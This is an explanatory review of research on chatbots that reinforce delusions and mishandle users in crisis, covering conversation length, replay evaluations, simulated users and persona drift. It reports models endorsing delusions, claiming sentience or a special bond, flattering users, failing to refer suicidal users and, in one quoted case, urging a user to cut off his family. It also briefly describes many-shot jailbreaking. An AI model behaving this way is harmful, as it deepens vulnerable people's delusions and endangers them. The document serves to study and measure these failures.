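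A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

If that is right, the conversation itself partly causes the user's state late in the conversation, so adjusting for distress is misleading. It also suggests one way a long history could make a model behave worse, since each bad reply stays in the context and makes the next one more likely.

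Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the order of events doesn't prove cause. A worsening psychotic episode or a turn toward mystical subjects could make both sides' messages more delusional for a while. The labeling may have contributed too, because the language model read the three preceding messages along with each one it labeled, which could have made neighboring labels more alike. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behavior would give stronger evidence, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke delusions in people.

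### What the OpenAI and MIT trial randomized

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran an experiment with 981 ordinary users. They asked each person to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned both the mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked).

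The researchers didn't randomize how much people used the chatbot. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. The researchers controlled for earlier levels of each outcome and found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and had more signs of problematic use.

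A randomized trial linked heavy ChatGPT use to loneliness, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link doesn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. A breakup, for example, might lead someone both to use ChatGPT more and to become lonelier. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after a week of use, so the starting level would already include any effect of that week. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall.

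The randomized part offers some evidence on what makes people talk longer. People assigned to the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, 11% more than the 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice. This modest difference is consistent with the idea that a chatbot's manner can prolong conversations. The assigned subject made a smaller difference, with people spending 5.12 minutes a day on personal conversations and 4.92 on non-personal ones. The personal prompts were mild, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for, so this comparison provides little evidence about people in crisis.

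Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked each day when they compared text with voice. The assigned mode had changed that time, so the adjustment raises the same problem as adjusting for distress that a conversation has caused. The adjusted differences are not purely the result of randomization.

The four main outcomes describe the users rather than the model's mistakes. The researchers also used classifiers to look for poor behavior by ChatGPT, such as ignoring a user's boundaries, but they compared it between text and voice rather than between short and long conversations, so we can't tell from the trial whether the model failed more often as conversations grew longer.

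### Trials that changed how much people used AI

A newer trial did randomize the amount of use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

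This is evidence that some of the link between AI use and loneliness is causal. But giving up AI did not help heavy daily users more than light ones, although we would expect it to if each extra minute did harm. It helped people more if their accounts were older.

The estimate has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the final survey, and 19% of those who remained in the 14-day group had used AI when they weren't supposed to. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial also changed people's total use rather than the length of each conversation, and an hour of use a day could be one long conversation or 30 short ones.

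*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, compared regular chats with a companion chatbot to word games over three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

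### Do vulnerable users actually talk for longer?

The confounding explanation requires vulnerable people to have longer conversations, which is plausible but not well established. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, but found no evidence that they used chatbots more intensively.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults for a year. Loneliness, mental-health status, impulsivity and the amount of AI use at the start did not reliably predict problematic use at the end. Age was the only personal characteristic examined that did. People's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use better, and using AI to manage feelings explained more of the link between those reasons and problematic use than frequent use did.

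These findings count against the simple explanation that lonely people talk the most and therefore have the most problems. They don't rule out confounding, because a small social network is far milder than psychosis or a suicidal crisis, and a sample of 114 probably includes few people in either state. Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only once, so some participants may have had the problem from the beginning.

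### Simulated users with equally long conversations

Researchers can simulate users so that they, rather than the users, set the length of each conversation. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate people based on their Reddit posts. One group came from 1,166 frequent posters in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. The other came from people who didn't post about mental health, matched to the first group by writing and activity. Each simulated user talked with a chatbot for 34 turns.

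The researchers scored how closely the language resembled posts about delusions, from 0 to 1. With GPT-5 as the chatbot, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for the first group and fell by 0.013 for the other. If real people respond this way, long conversations would be risky mainly for people who are already vulnerable, so length and vulnerability wouldn't be rival explanations.

When the researchers gave GPT-5 the user's current score at each turn, the first group's score fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising. The chatbot's replies therefore affected the score, at least in simulation. But two language models can drift together in ways that a person and a model wouldn't, and the score measures language, not whether a reply broke a rule.

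Real users also did not control the length of conversations in OpenAI's long-conversation test, which ran to 40 turns. Morrin describes a chart from the test showing that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed more stable. This suggests that longer conversations can make a model's replies worse, and that training can reduce the effect. But later messages in the scenarios may also have been harder to answer well.

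### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Length weakens the model | The same message gets more bad replies after a longer history |
| Vulnerable users have longer conversations | The gap shrinks among users who were equally distressed beforehand |
| Failures lengthen conversations | Users randomly assigned a less flattering model leave sooner |
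| Long conversations contain more replies | The rate per conversation rises with length, but the rate per reply doesn't |

Replay experiments can test whether length makes the model behave worse, because researchers choose the conversation history. The other predictions need data about real users, most of which only developers have. A developer could compare the same person's short and long conversations, which would control for stable differences between people, such as a chronic illness. It wouldn't control for temporary changes, since a person may have their longest conversations when they are doing worst.

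Developers could also randomize something that changes conversation length without changing the model. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during very long sessions. If OpenAI randomly showed the suggestion earlier to some users, and those users then had fewer bad replies, shorter conversations would be the likely reason. The comparison would have to include everyone in each group, because people who accept a break may differ from those who ignore it. It would also have to count bad replies across all of a person's conversations, in case people took the break and then resumed in a new conversation.

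Transcripts alone won't be enough, because two people can write similar messages in very different mental states. Morrin proposes asking users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behavior. With consent, researchers could also link donated transcripts to health records. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on harmful cases and on worrying patterns of use that didn't lead to reported harm, which the 19 logs don't include.

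## What changes when the same message comes after a longer history?

Some models reply worse to the same message after a longer history, while others reply better. Replay experiments keep the final message the same, so differences between users can't explain this. But most of these experiments change both the number of earlier messages and their content, so the cause could be what the extra messages contain rather than how many there are.

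### How DelusionEval replays real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the chat logs from their earlier study of people who had reported harm from chatbots. They cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 chatbot behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. For each behavior, they kept up to 50 windows in which the original chatbot had clearly shown it. This left 589 different histories from 18 people.

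A window with ten user messages gives ten tests. In the first, the tested model receives only the first user message. In the second, it receives that message, the original chatbot's reply and the second user message, and so on. The tested model's own replies never enter the history.

A judge, GPT-5.1, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how clearly it shows the behavior. A reply counts if its score reaches a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behavior. The model's rate is the share of its graded replies that count.

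A low rate is good for harmful behaviors, but a high rate is good for discouraging self-harm. The right target for discouraging self-harm isn't necessarily 100%, because the judge grades every reply in the window and counts a reply that doesn't discourage self-harm as a failure even if the user's latest message was about something else.

The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 mini showed delusional behavior in 11.2% of replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.6% and Grok 4.20 in about 70%. Larger models did not always have lower rates. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user or claimed a special bond in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

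### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

Moore and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation added before each window. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A longer history usually contains more bad replies for the model to copy. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each 100 extra messages while holding constant the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behavior:

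| Behavior of GPT-5.4 | Change per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|
| Attachment to the user (romantic, friendly or "unique") | about +6 percentage points |
| Delusional (such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience) | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy | no clear effect |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | no clear effect |

GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in fewer than 1% of replies even without the extra messages, so the experiment could easily have missed a small change.

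Moore and colleagues conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's accumulated earlier replies. But they adjust for only one behavior at a time, and the extra messages also contain the user's growing beliefs, declarations of love and other kinds of bad reply. A model's behavior might change after a hundred more messages about a secret mission but not after a hundred about cooking.

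The self-harm figures are also hard to compare because they come from different sets of windows. The 30.0% is GPT-5.4's rate on all 40 windows chosen for that behavior, while the 41.1% can include only windows with at least 350 messages before them. Suppose GPT-5.4 fails in 20% of replies in windows from early in a conversation and 40% in later ones, and half the replies come from each. Its overall rate is 30%, and leaving out the early windows would raise it to 40% even if the added messages had no effect. Moore and colleagues report results on a constant set of windows for delusional behavior and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

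The 40 windows also come from only six people. In earlier validation work, the judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with the majority of human annotators on only about 80% of items. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge reads the history along with the reply, so a longer history could have affected its verdicts as well as GPT-5.4's behavior.

### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

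GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies in the selected windows (about 64%). Yet when Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, it behaved much better than the transcripts would suggest:

| Behavior | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Attachment to the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
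| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Moore and colleagues had chosen the conversations for their harmful replies, so they expected a drop, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Some of those replies were harmful by chance, and a second attempt at the same context will often turn out better.

For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving a delusional reply in each of 500 contexts and a 20% chance in each of another 500. It replies once in each context, and a researcher keeps the 500 contexts where the reply was delusional, 400 from the riskier half and 100 from the other. The original rate in this collection is 100%, because the researcher kept only contexts with delusional replies. If the same model replies again in these contexts, about 340 replies will be delusional (400 × 80% + 100 × 20%), or 68%. That is still higher than the 50% for all 1,000 contexts,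 because the riskier contexts were more likely to be kept.

Selection should also make good behaviors less common in the replays than in the original transcripts. Moore and colleagues chose some windows because the chatbot had discouraged violence, and in those windows the rate of discouragement fell from 19.1% in the transcripts to 7.2% in the GPT-4o replay. For discouraging self-harm, the rate rose slightly, from 28.0% to 30.0%. Selection may not explain every difference, because the original products also had system prompts and sometimes stored memory, which the replays left out, and people may have used other versions of GPT-4o. If those missing features made the original replies worse, DelusionEval underestimates how often misbehavior occurs in real products.

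Comparing a new model with the original transcripts overstates its progress. GPT-5.4's delusional rate is 70.6 points below the transcripts but only 34.7 points below the GPT-4o rerun. Even the smaller gap may overstate GPT-5.4's improvement, because GPT-4o had already failed in most of the contexts. Anthropic's replays of conversations that older Claude models sometimes handled badly can favor newer models for the same reason.

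### No history, 50 turns or 116

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used one invented conversation instead of hundreds of real ones. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe reality is a computer simulation, and an early version of GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's side. The conversation had 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot were interpreting odd perceptions as signs of the simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

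The researchers sent 12 test messages to five models with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. In one message, Lee wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to cut off his family. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and on four protective ones, such as challenging the delusion or directing Lee to outside help. A reply's risk score is its average on the risky behaviors, and its safety score is its average on the protective ones.

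| Model and score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, risk | 0.90 | about 1.7 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, safety | 1.71 | 2.71 | about 2.6 |

The two approximate figures are calculated from each model's overall average. Judging from those averages, the scores for 116 turns also include three messages that the models received only with the full history, one of them a veiled expression of suicidal intent. Part of the change in the last column may come from these extra messages. In tests on only the 12 shared messages, risk still rose significantly with history for GPT-4o and Gemini, while safety rose significantly for Claude and GPT-5.2. Grok 4.1 Fast, the fifth model, had a risk score of 1.65 with no history, and its increase narrowly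 missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

When Lee asked whether the chatbot was sending thoughts directly into his mind, Gemini denied it with no history but confirmed it after 116 turns. GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction. When Lee asked for experiments to prove that the world was a simulation, GPT-5.2 with no history rejected the theory but offered some perceptual tests. After 50 turns, it refused and warned him that his interpretations were becoming fixed.

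Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped the shared story, apologized for its part in it (although GPT-5 had written the earlier replies) and urged Lee to contact someone. But after the full history, it assured Lee, "The ledger is real. Our resonance is real," even while trying to talk him out of recruiting followers.

Each score comes from a single reply per message, although five repeats of two of the tests gave mostly consistent results. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they did know how much history came before it, which could have influenced their scores. The experiment also used only one conversation, which became more extreme as it got longer. Nicholls and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the effects, and that the risk required both a delusional story and enough text for it to take hold. That is plausible, but they had no long, ordinary conversation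 or short, extreme one for comparison.

History made GPT-5.2 safer in this experiment and GPT-5.4 less safe in DelusionEval. These results may be compatible because the experiments started with different amounts of history. With no history, GPT-5.2 had no information about Lee, so the first 50 turns gave it evidence that he was ill. The DelusionEval windows already contained up to 20 messages from a troubled conversation. GPT-5.4 may have had most of the warning signs it needed, and the extra messages may mainly have made it more likely to play along. If so, some history helps a model detect danger, but much more history makes the model less likely to act on that danger. Claude scored lower on safety at 116 turns than at 50, which fits this idea, but the three extra messages could also explain the drop.

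### Copying patterns in the conversation

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how history changes a model's replies. The simplest is imitation: language models continue the patterns in their context, which is why a user can show a model three examples of a format and get a fourth. This ability, known as in-context learning, can override safety training. Nicholls and colleagues cite many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with examples of a behavior the model would normally avoid. The more examples the context contains, the more likely the model is to produce the behavior.

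*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives a harmless example in which a model, under one overly detailed prompt, became more likely to reply with a bare acknowledgment once it had already done so. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with real controllers' messages. But the models imitated those messages too. When the controllers had volunteered wind and altimeter data, the models did the same and made up the values.

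A model may also copy the genre of a conversation. Grok sometimes wrote in its reasoning that Lee seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was. In DelusionEval, Qwen3.5-397B often justified its replies in its reasoning as creative writing or role-play. A history full of talk about simulations and awakenings looks like science fiction, and a model that treats it as fiction has no reason to be concerned about the user.

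### Staying consistent with earlier replies

A model may give special weight to text it appears to have written. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on tasks such as coding and math, with instructions given in pieces over several turns. They replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, final answers scored an average of 0.027 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

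Removing the replies also shortened the history, so Li and colleagues ran a second version on 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The short version improved scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. In these conversations, the content of the earlier replies lowered the scores, and their length made almost no difference.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. The 63.7% partly reflects how they chose the conversations. For tasks that could only end in a right or wrong answer, they chose conversations that had ended in a wrong one, so no replacement could make the result worse.

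Other experiments found similar effects. In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used, larger models handled a long context better but were no less likely to repeat errors after seeing their own earlier ones. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that mistakes in the context could mislead models even on questions they had at first answered confidently. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found the problem in about 14% of turns in 150 real conversations. Most often, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had tried to correct it.

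These experiments mostly measure accuracy, but the same tendency could explain why a chatbot that has called a delusion true has trouble calling it false later. Removing old replies doesn't always help. The title of a 2026 paper on agents, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, describes one exception. An agent may still have to deal with the results of a mistake after the record of it is gone.

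### Losing early instructions

An instruction at the start of a conversation can lose influence as more text follows it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to begin every reply with the letter "o". The model does so once and then stops.

One explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 100%, so new text competes with old text for a share. If the model weighed all tokens equally, the share for an instruction would be:

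share of attention = tokens in the instruction ÷ tokens in the context

If a model weighed all tokens equally, a 500-token system prompt would get 50% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1.7% in one of 30,000. Real models don't weigh tokens equally, but *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that increasing the attention to an instruction made models follow it more closely, though they also began to echo it in their replies. This supports the idea that reduced attention is one cause of weaker instruction-following in longer contexts.

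*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by a different Li and colleagues in which language models drifted significantly from their original instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

This mechanism can't explain the results for Lee, because Nicholls and colleagues gave the models no custom system prompt. A model's safety training is also not text in the context, so it doesn't lose its share of attention in the same way. The mechanism matters more in products that rely partly on a system prompt for safety, such as Claude's consumer app.

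### Drifting away from the assistant character

Developers train a model to behave like a helpful, careful assistant, but it can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this assistant character in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The "assistant axis" is the direction from the average activations for these roles to the activations for the model's default behavior. A model's position on the axis shows how close it is to its usual character.

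The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but drifted far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious. These subjects are also common in the conversations of people who report harm from chatbots.

Lu and colleagues found that a model's drift depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than the length of the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. In one conversation, Qwen played an insider-trading broker and readily gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back toward the assistant end and refused the next harmful request about half the time. A long emotional conversation may therefore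 keep a model away from its usual character because the user keeps sending emotional messages, and a change of subject may bring it back.

Models that had drifted further from the assistant end on one turn were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance doesn't fully predict harm, since an angel persona and a demon persona are about equally far from the assistant but not equally dangerous.

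The second result is stronger evidence of a cause. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis and pushed the activations back whenever they fell below it. When prompts asked Qwen and Llama to play a harmful character, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' performance on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which the models had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, and the same user messages got more careful replies with the minimum in place. But these replays were individual examples with invented users, and none of the three models was among the most capable available.

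### Does length itself do harm?

A direct test would put the same message after a long, ordinary text and after an equally long personal one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, came close to this with 14 models and 3,298 fixed messages designed to draw out agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorsed something it should have corrected or questioned.

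A long analytical text with nothing personal in it slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. A conversation that revealed someone's personality and circumstances increased it, even when someone else sent the final message. The largest increase, 7 percentage points, came from a short profile that matched the user and was placed directly before the message.

The evidence therefore suggests that sycophancy depends on the content of the history, not its length. DelusionEval likewise found no clear effect of extra messages on sycophancy. Length does seem to lower accuracy on some tasks, such as the running-total task, and it can weaken the effect of early instructions. A long conversation also contains more material for every other mechanism to act on, including more bad replies for the model to copy and a more detailed delusion for it to continue.

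A long history isn't necessary for a dangerous reply, either. When Lee wrote that he wanted to cut off his family, with no earlier messages in the conversation, Grok told him to block their texts, change his phone number and move if he had to.

Nobody has yet run the comparison that would show whether a longer history by itself makes models respond worse to delusions and self-harm. Researchers could take the DelusionEval windows with 350 earlier messages and replace those messages with 350 ordinary ones, ideally from the same person. If GPT-5.4 still failed to discourage self-harm more often than it did with no earlier messages, length itself would be a cause. If the increase disappeared, limiting the length of conversations would help only by keeping harmful material out of the context.

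## Do models respond worse to vulnerable users?

Some models respond worse to vulnerable users. In one controlled comparison, several open-weight models became much less likely to direct a distressed user to sources of help when the user also had a delusion, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 barely changed. But a model can also have a higher failure rate with vulnerable users even if it treats everyone the same way, because a reply that is harmless to most people can still harm someone vulnerable.

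### Same replies, different failure rates

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether they could catch a disease from a door handle. For most of them, "that's very unlikely" is a good answer. But 100 of them have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and have asked similar questions many times that day. Reassurance briefly relieves their fear, which encourages them to seek more and so helps keep the disorder going. The chatbot reassures 80% of each group and gives false medical information to another 1%.

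| | Users without OCD | Users with OCD | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate if only false information counts | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate if reassuring someone with OCD also counts | 1% | 81% | 1.8% |

Under the broader definition, the model fails people with OCD 81 times as often as other people, although it replies to both groups in the same way. The 81% figure is reasonable to publish because these users are worse off, but it isn't evidence that OCD makes the model behave differently.

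If a model gives worse replies to vulnerable people, something in their messages is triggering bad behavior that the developer needs to prevent. If it gives everyone the same replies but these harm vulnerable people more, the model has to start treating them differently, which it can do only if it recognizes them.

Clinical data can suggest who is most easily harmed. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of chatbot-linked psychosis cases at one large medical center involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This figure doesn't measure the risk to first-episode patients or show whether chatbots respond differently to them than to other users.

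### The same distress with and without a delusion

Researchers can test how a user trait affects a model's behavior by changing only that trait. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. The simulated users were 30 invented people based on 40 real reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each person appeared in two versions, one with distress alone and one with the same distress and a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient or that the person had received a spiritual revelation.

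A language model played the user for 16 turns. Both versions opened with the same casual messages, and the user then became more distressed on a fixed schedule. In the last four turns, the user disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm someone else.

The models recognized distress about equally often whether or not it was part of a delusion, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to professional or social support when it was. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a disclosure of self-harm by directing the user to help, but when the self-harm was part of a delusion, it told the user that the act was meaningful. The effect was almost absent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, moderate in Llama-3.3-70B, and severe in three smaller open-weight models.

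Aquilina and colleagues also measured how often the models confirmed a delusion:

| Model | Replies that confirmed a delusion, when the user had one |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 | under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53% to 61% |

When the user expressed no delusion, the figure was below 6% for every model. That contrast is weaker evidence than the drop in referrals, because a model has little opportunity to confirm a delusion that the user hasn't expressed. The referral rates are more comparable because a user who discloses self-harm needs support in either version.

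The researchers then tried to close the gap with extra instructions. Having the model assess the user's distress before replying made its replies safer in ordinary distress, but not when the user was delusional. We would expect this if the models had already detected the distress but failed to respond to it appropriately. Having the model check for delusions and then write itself a recommendation on how to respond helped, but referrals remained below their level without a delusion. The models that most needed this check were also unreliable at detecting delusions.

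*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes other research that found a similar gap, with chatbots good at spotting distress but frequently failing to refer users to resources.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the simulated user had to write different messages in the two versions. Two raters with clinical training checked a sample, and their labels matched the intended level of distress well (a weighted kappa of 0.81) but the intended presence or absence of a delusion only moderately (0.57). If some of the "delusional" messages didn't sound delusional, the true effect could be larger than measured. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, so the same models might do better in products that leave reasoning on.

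### Thirty kinds of vulnerable user

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, built an auditing system called SIM-VAIL to study how vulnerable people differ from each other and in what they want from a chatbot. They combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six intentions, such as seeking agreement, permission for something risky or emotional closeness. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations with a median length of 8 turns and a maximum of 10. *Nature Medicine* has since published a revised version as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026).

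A model grader scored every turn, and each conversation as a whole, on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk. Two are general ratings of how concerning the chatbot's behavior was and how good its reply was as therapy. The others cover specific problems, including poor responses to self-harm, agreement with unsafe ideas, help with risky plans, repeated reassurance, encouragement of dependence, and replies that play down, stigmatize or glamorize symptoms.

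For each vulnerability, the table shows how concerning the chatbots' behavior was and gives the researchers' examples of how a well-meant reply could make the vulnerability worse.

| Vulnerability | Concerning behavior | A reply that can do harm when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | highest | Agreeing that the neighbors are spying on the user |
| Mania (abnormally high energy and confidence) | highest | Enthusiasm for exciting plans that leave little time for sleep |
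| Depression | intermediate | Calling the user's withdrawal from other people understandable |
| Insecure attachment (fear of abandonment) | intermediate | Strong declarations of care when the user asks for them |
| OCD | lowest | Reassurance about contamination |

The chatbots' behavior also depended on what the user wanted. It was most concerning when users wanted admiration for an extreme state or wanted to rely on the chatbot emotionally, and least concerning when they wanted reassurance. Users with OCD generally got low-risk replies, except when they sought closeness or help with a risky plan. Users with depression got concerning replies mainly when they romanticized their suffering, and users with mania mainly when they played down their symptoms.

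These results mix the two effects. Agreeing that the neighbors are spying would be a bad reply to anyone, whereas reassurance is bad mainly for someone with OCD. OCD had the lowest scores, which is odd because repeated reassurance is one of the researchers' main examples of harm. The chatbots may have handled those requests well, or the general score may have given little weight to harm that looks like ordinary kindness.

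The ranking compares psychiatric profiles only with each other, so it can't show whether vulnerable users get worse replies than everyone else. The scores are also average ratings from 1 to 10, not the share of conversations in which a chatbot failed.

Risk depended on the user more for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk of the nine models and stayed low across user profiles, while GPT-4o did worse with users who had psychosis or mania than with those who had OCD. Grok 4 had the highest risk. Both Grok 4 and Grok 3 gave concerning responses to most users, especially manic ones. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok.

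Concerning behavior also increased as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. However, a reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* criticized how the first version measured this, because the simulated user could end a conversation early after drawing out a violation, and the researchers then filled in the missing turns with the last score.

That method can create an upward trend by itself. Suppose every reply has a 10% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 1, and the conversation stops at the first 10. The average score is 1.9 on the first turn. By turn 10, about 65% of conversations have stopped (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and carrying their final scores forward raises the average to 6.9. The reviewer asked for further analysis and was satisfied with the revised version.

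The same reviewer objected that rising risk doesn't prove a "loop", in which the chatbot makes the user worse and the user then draws out worse replies. A chatbot could keep getting worse regardless of what the user wrote. Telling the two apart would require changing a reply partway through the conversation and seeing whether the user calmed down. The researchers added such tests to the revision.

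### Older and newer models in a crisis

The largest of these studies suggests that newer models respond much better to vulnerable users than older ones did. Transluce tested models released between May 2024 and July 2026 with 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%.

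Among the newest models, a person with delusions could face 18 times as much risk with one model as with another. The figures for the older models may not reflect how they behaved in the consumer apps that most people used, because developers had already removed them from those apps and Transluce could test them only through the API.

Many of Transluce's simulated users are deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than for estimating rates in real use.

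Most models still helped too readily with tasks such as writing farewell notes when a user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task" (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*).

The farewell letter case looks more like the OCD example than like the results in *Lost in Delusion*. Writing a farewell letter is an ordinary task, and the model fails by doing it as usual for someone it may endanger. A developer who checks only whether models treat vulnerable people worse than others could miss this problem.

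Models increasingly give replies that contain both the harmful material and a suggestion to seek support. This is an improvement over older models, which more often provided the material with no such suggestion. But such a reply would pass a test that checks only for a crisis line and fail one that checks only for harmful material.

Mpathic, which advises AI labs on high-risk conversations, tested six models with role plays about suicide. Fifty clinicians designed the 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the models generally did well when the risk was explicit and less well when it wasn't. They had more trouble with eating disorders, where users often presented dangerous habits as dieting, discipline or fitness. Mpathic's clients include the labs whose models it tests, but its finding on subtle risk agrees with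 Transluce's.

### How realistic are simulated users?

Researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that might make them worse, so they have good reason to simulate these users instead. Pat Pataranutaporn's team at MIT simulated more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases. In MIT Media Lab's *the chatbot delusion crisis*, Pataranutaporn described the approach as a first step in the absence of better data and good human studies.

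For the revised SIM-VAIL study, 27 clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' messages at an average of 4.14 out of 5, and 80% of their ratings were 4 or 5. But they rated single exchanges, and a conversation can be unrealistic even when each message is plausible, for instance if the user discloses symptoms too readily or never changes the subject.

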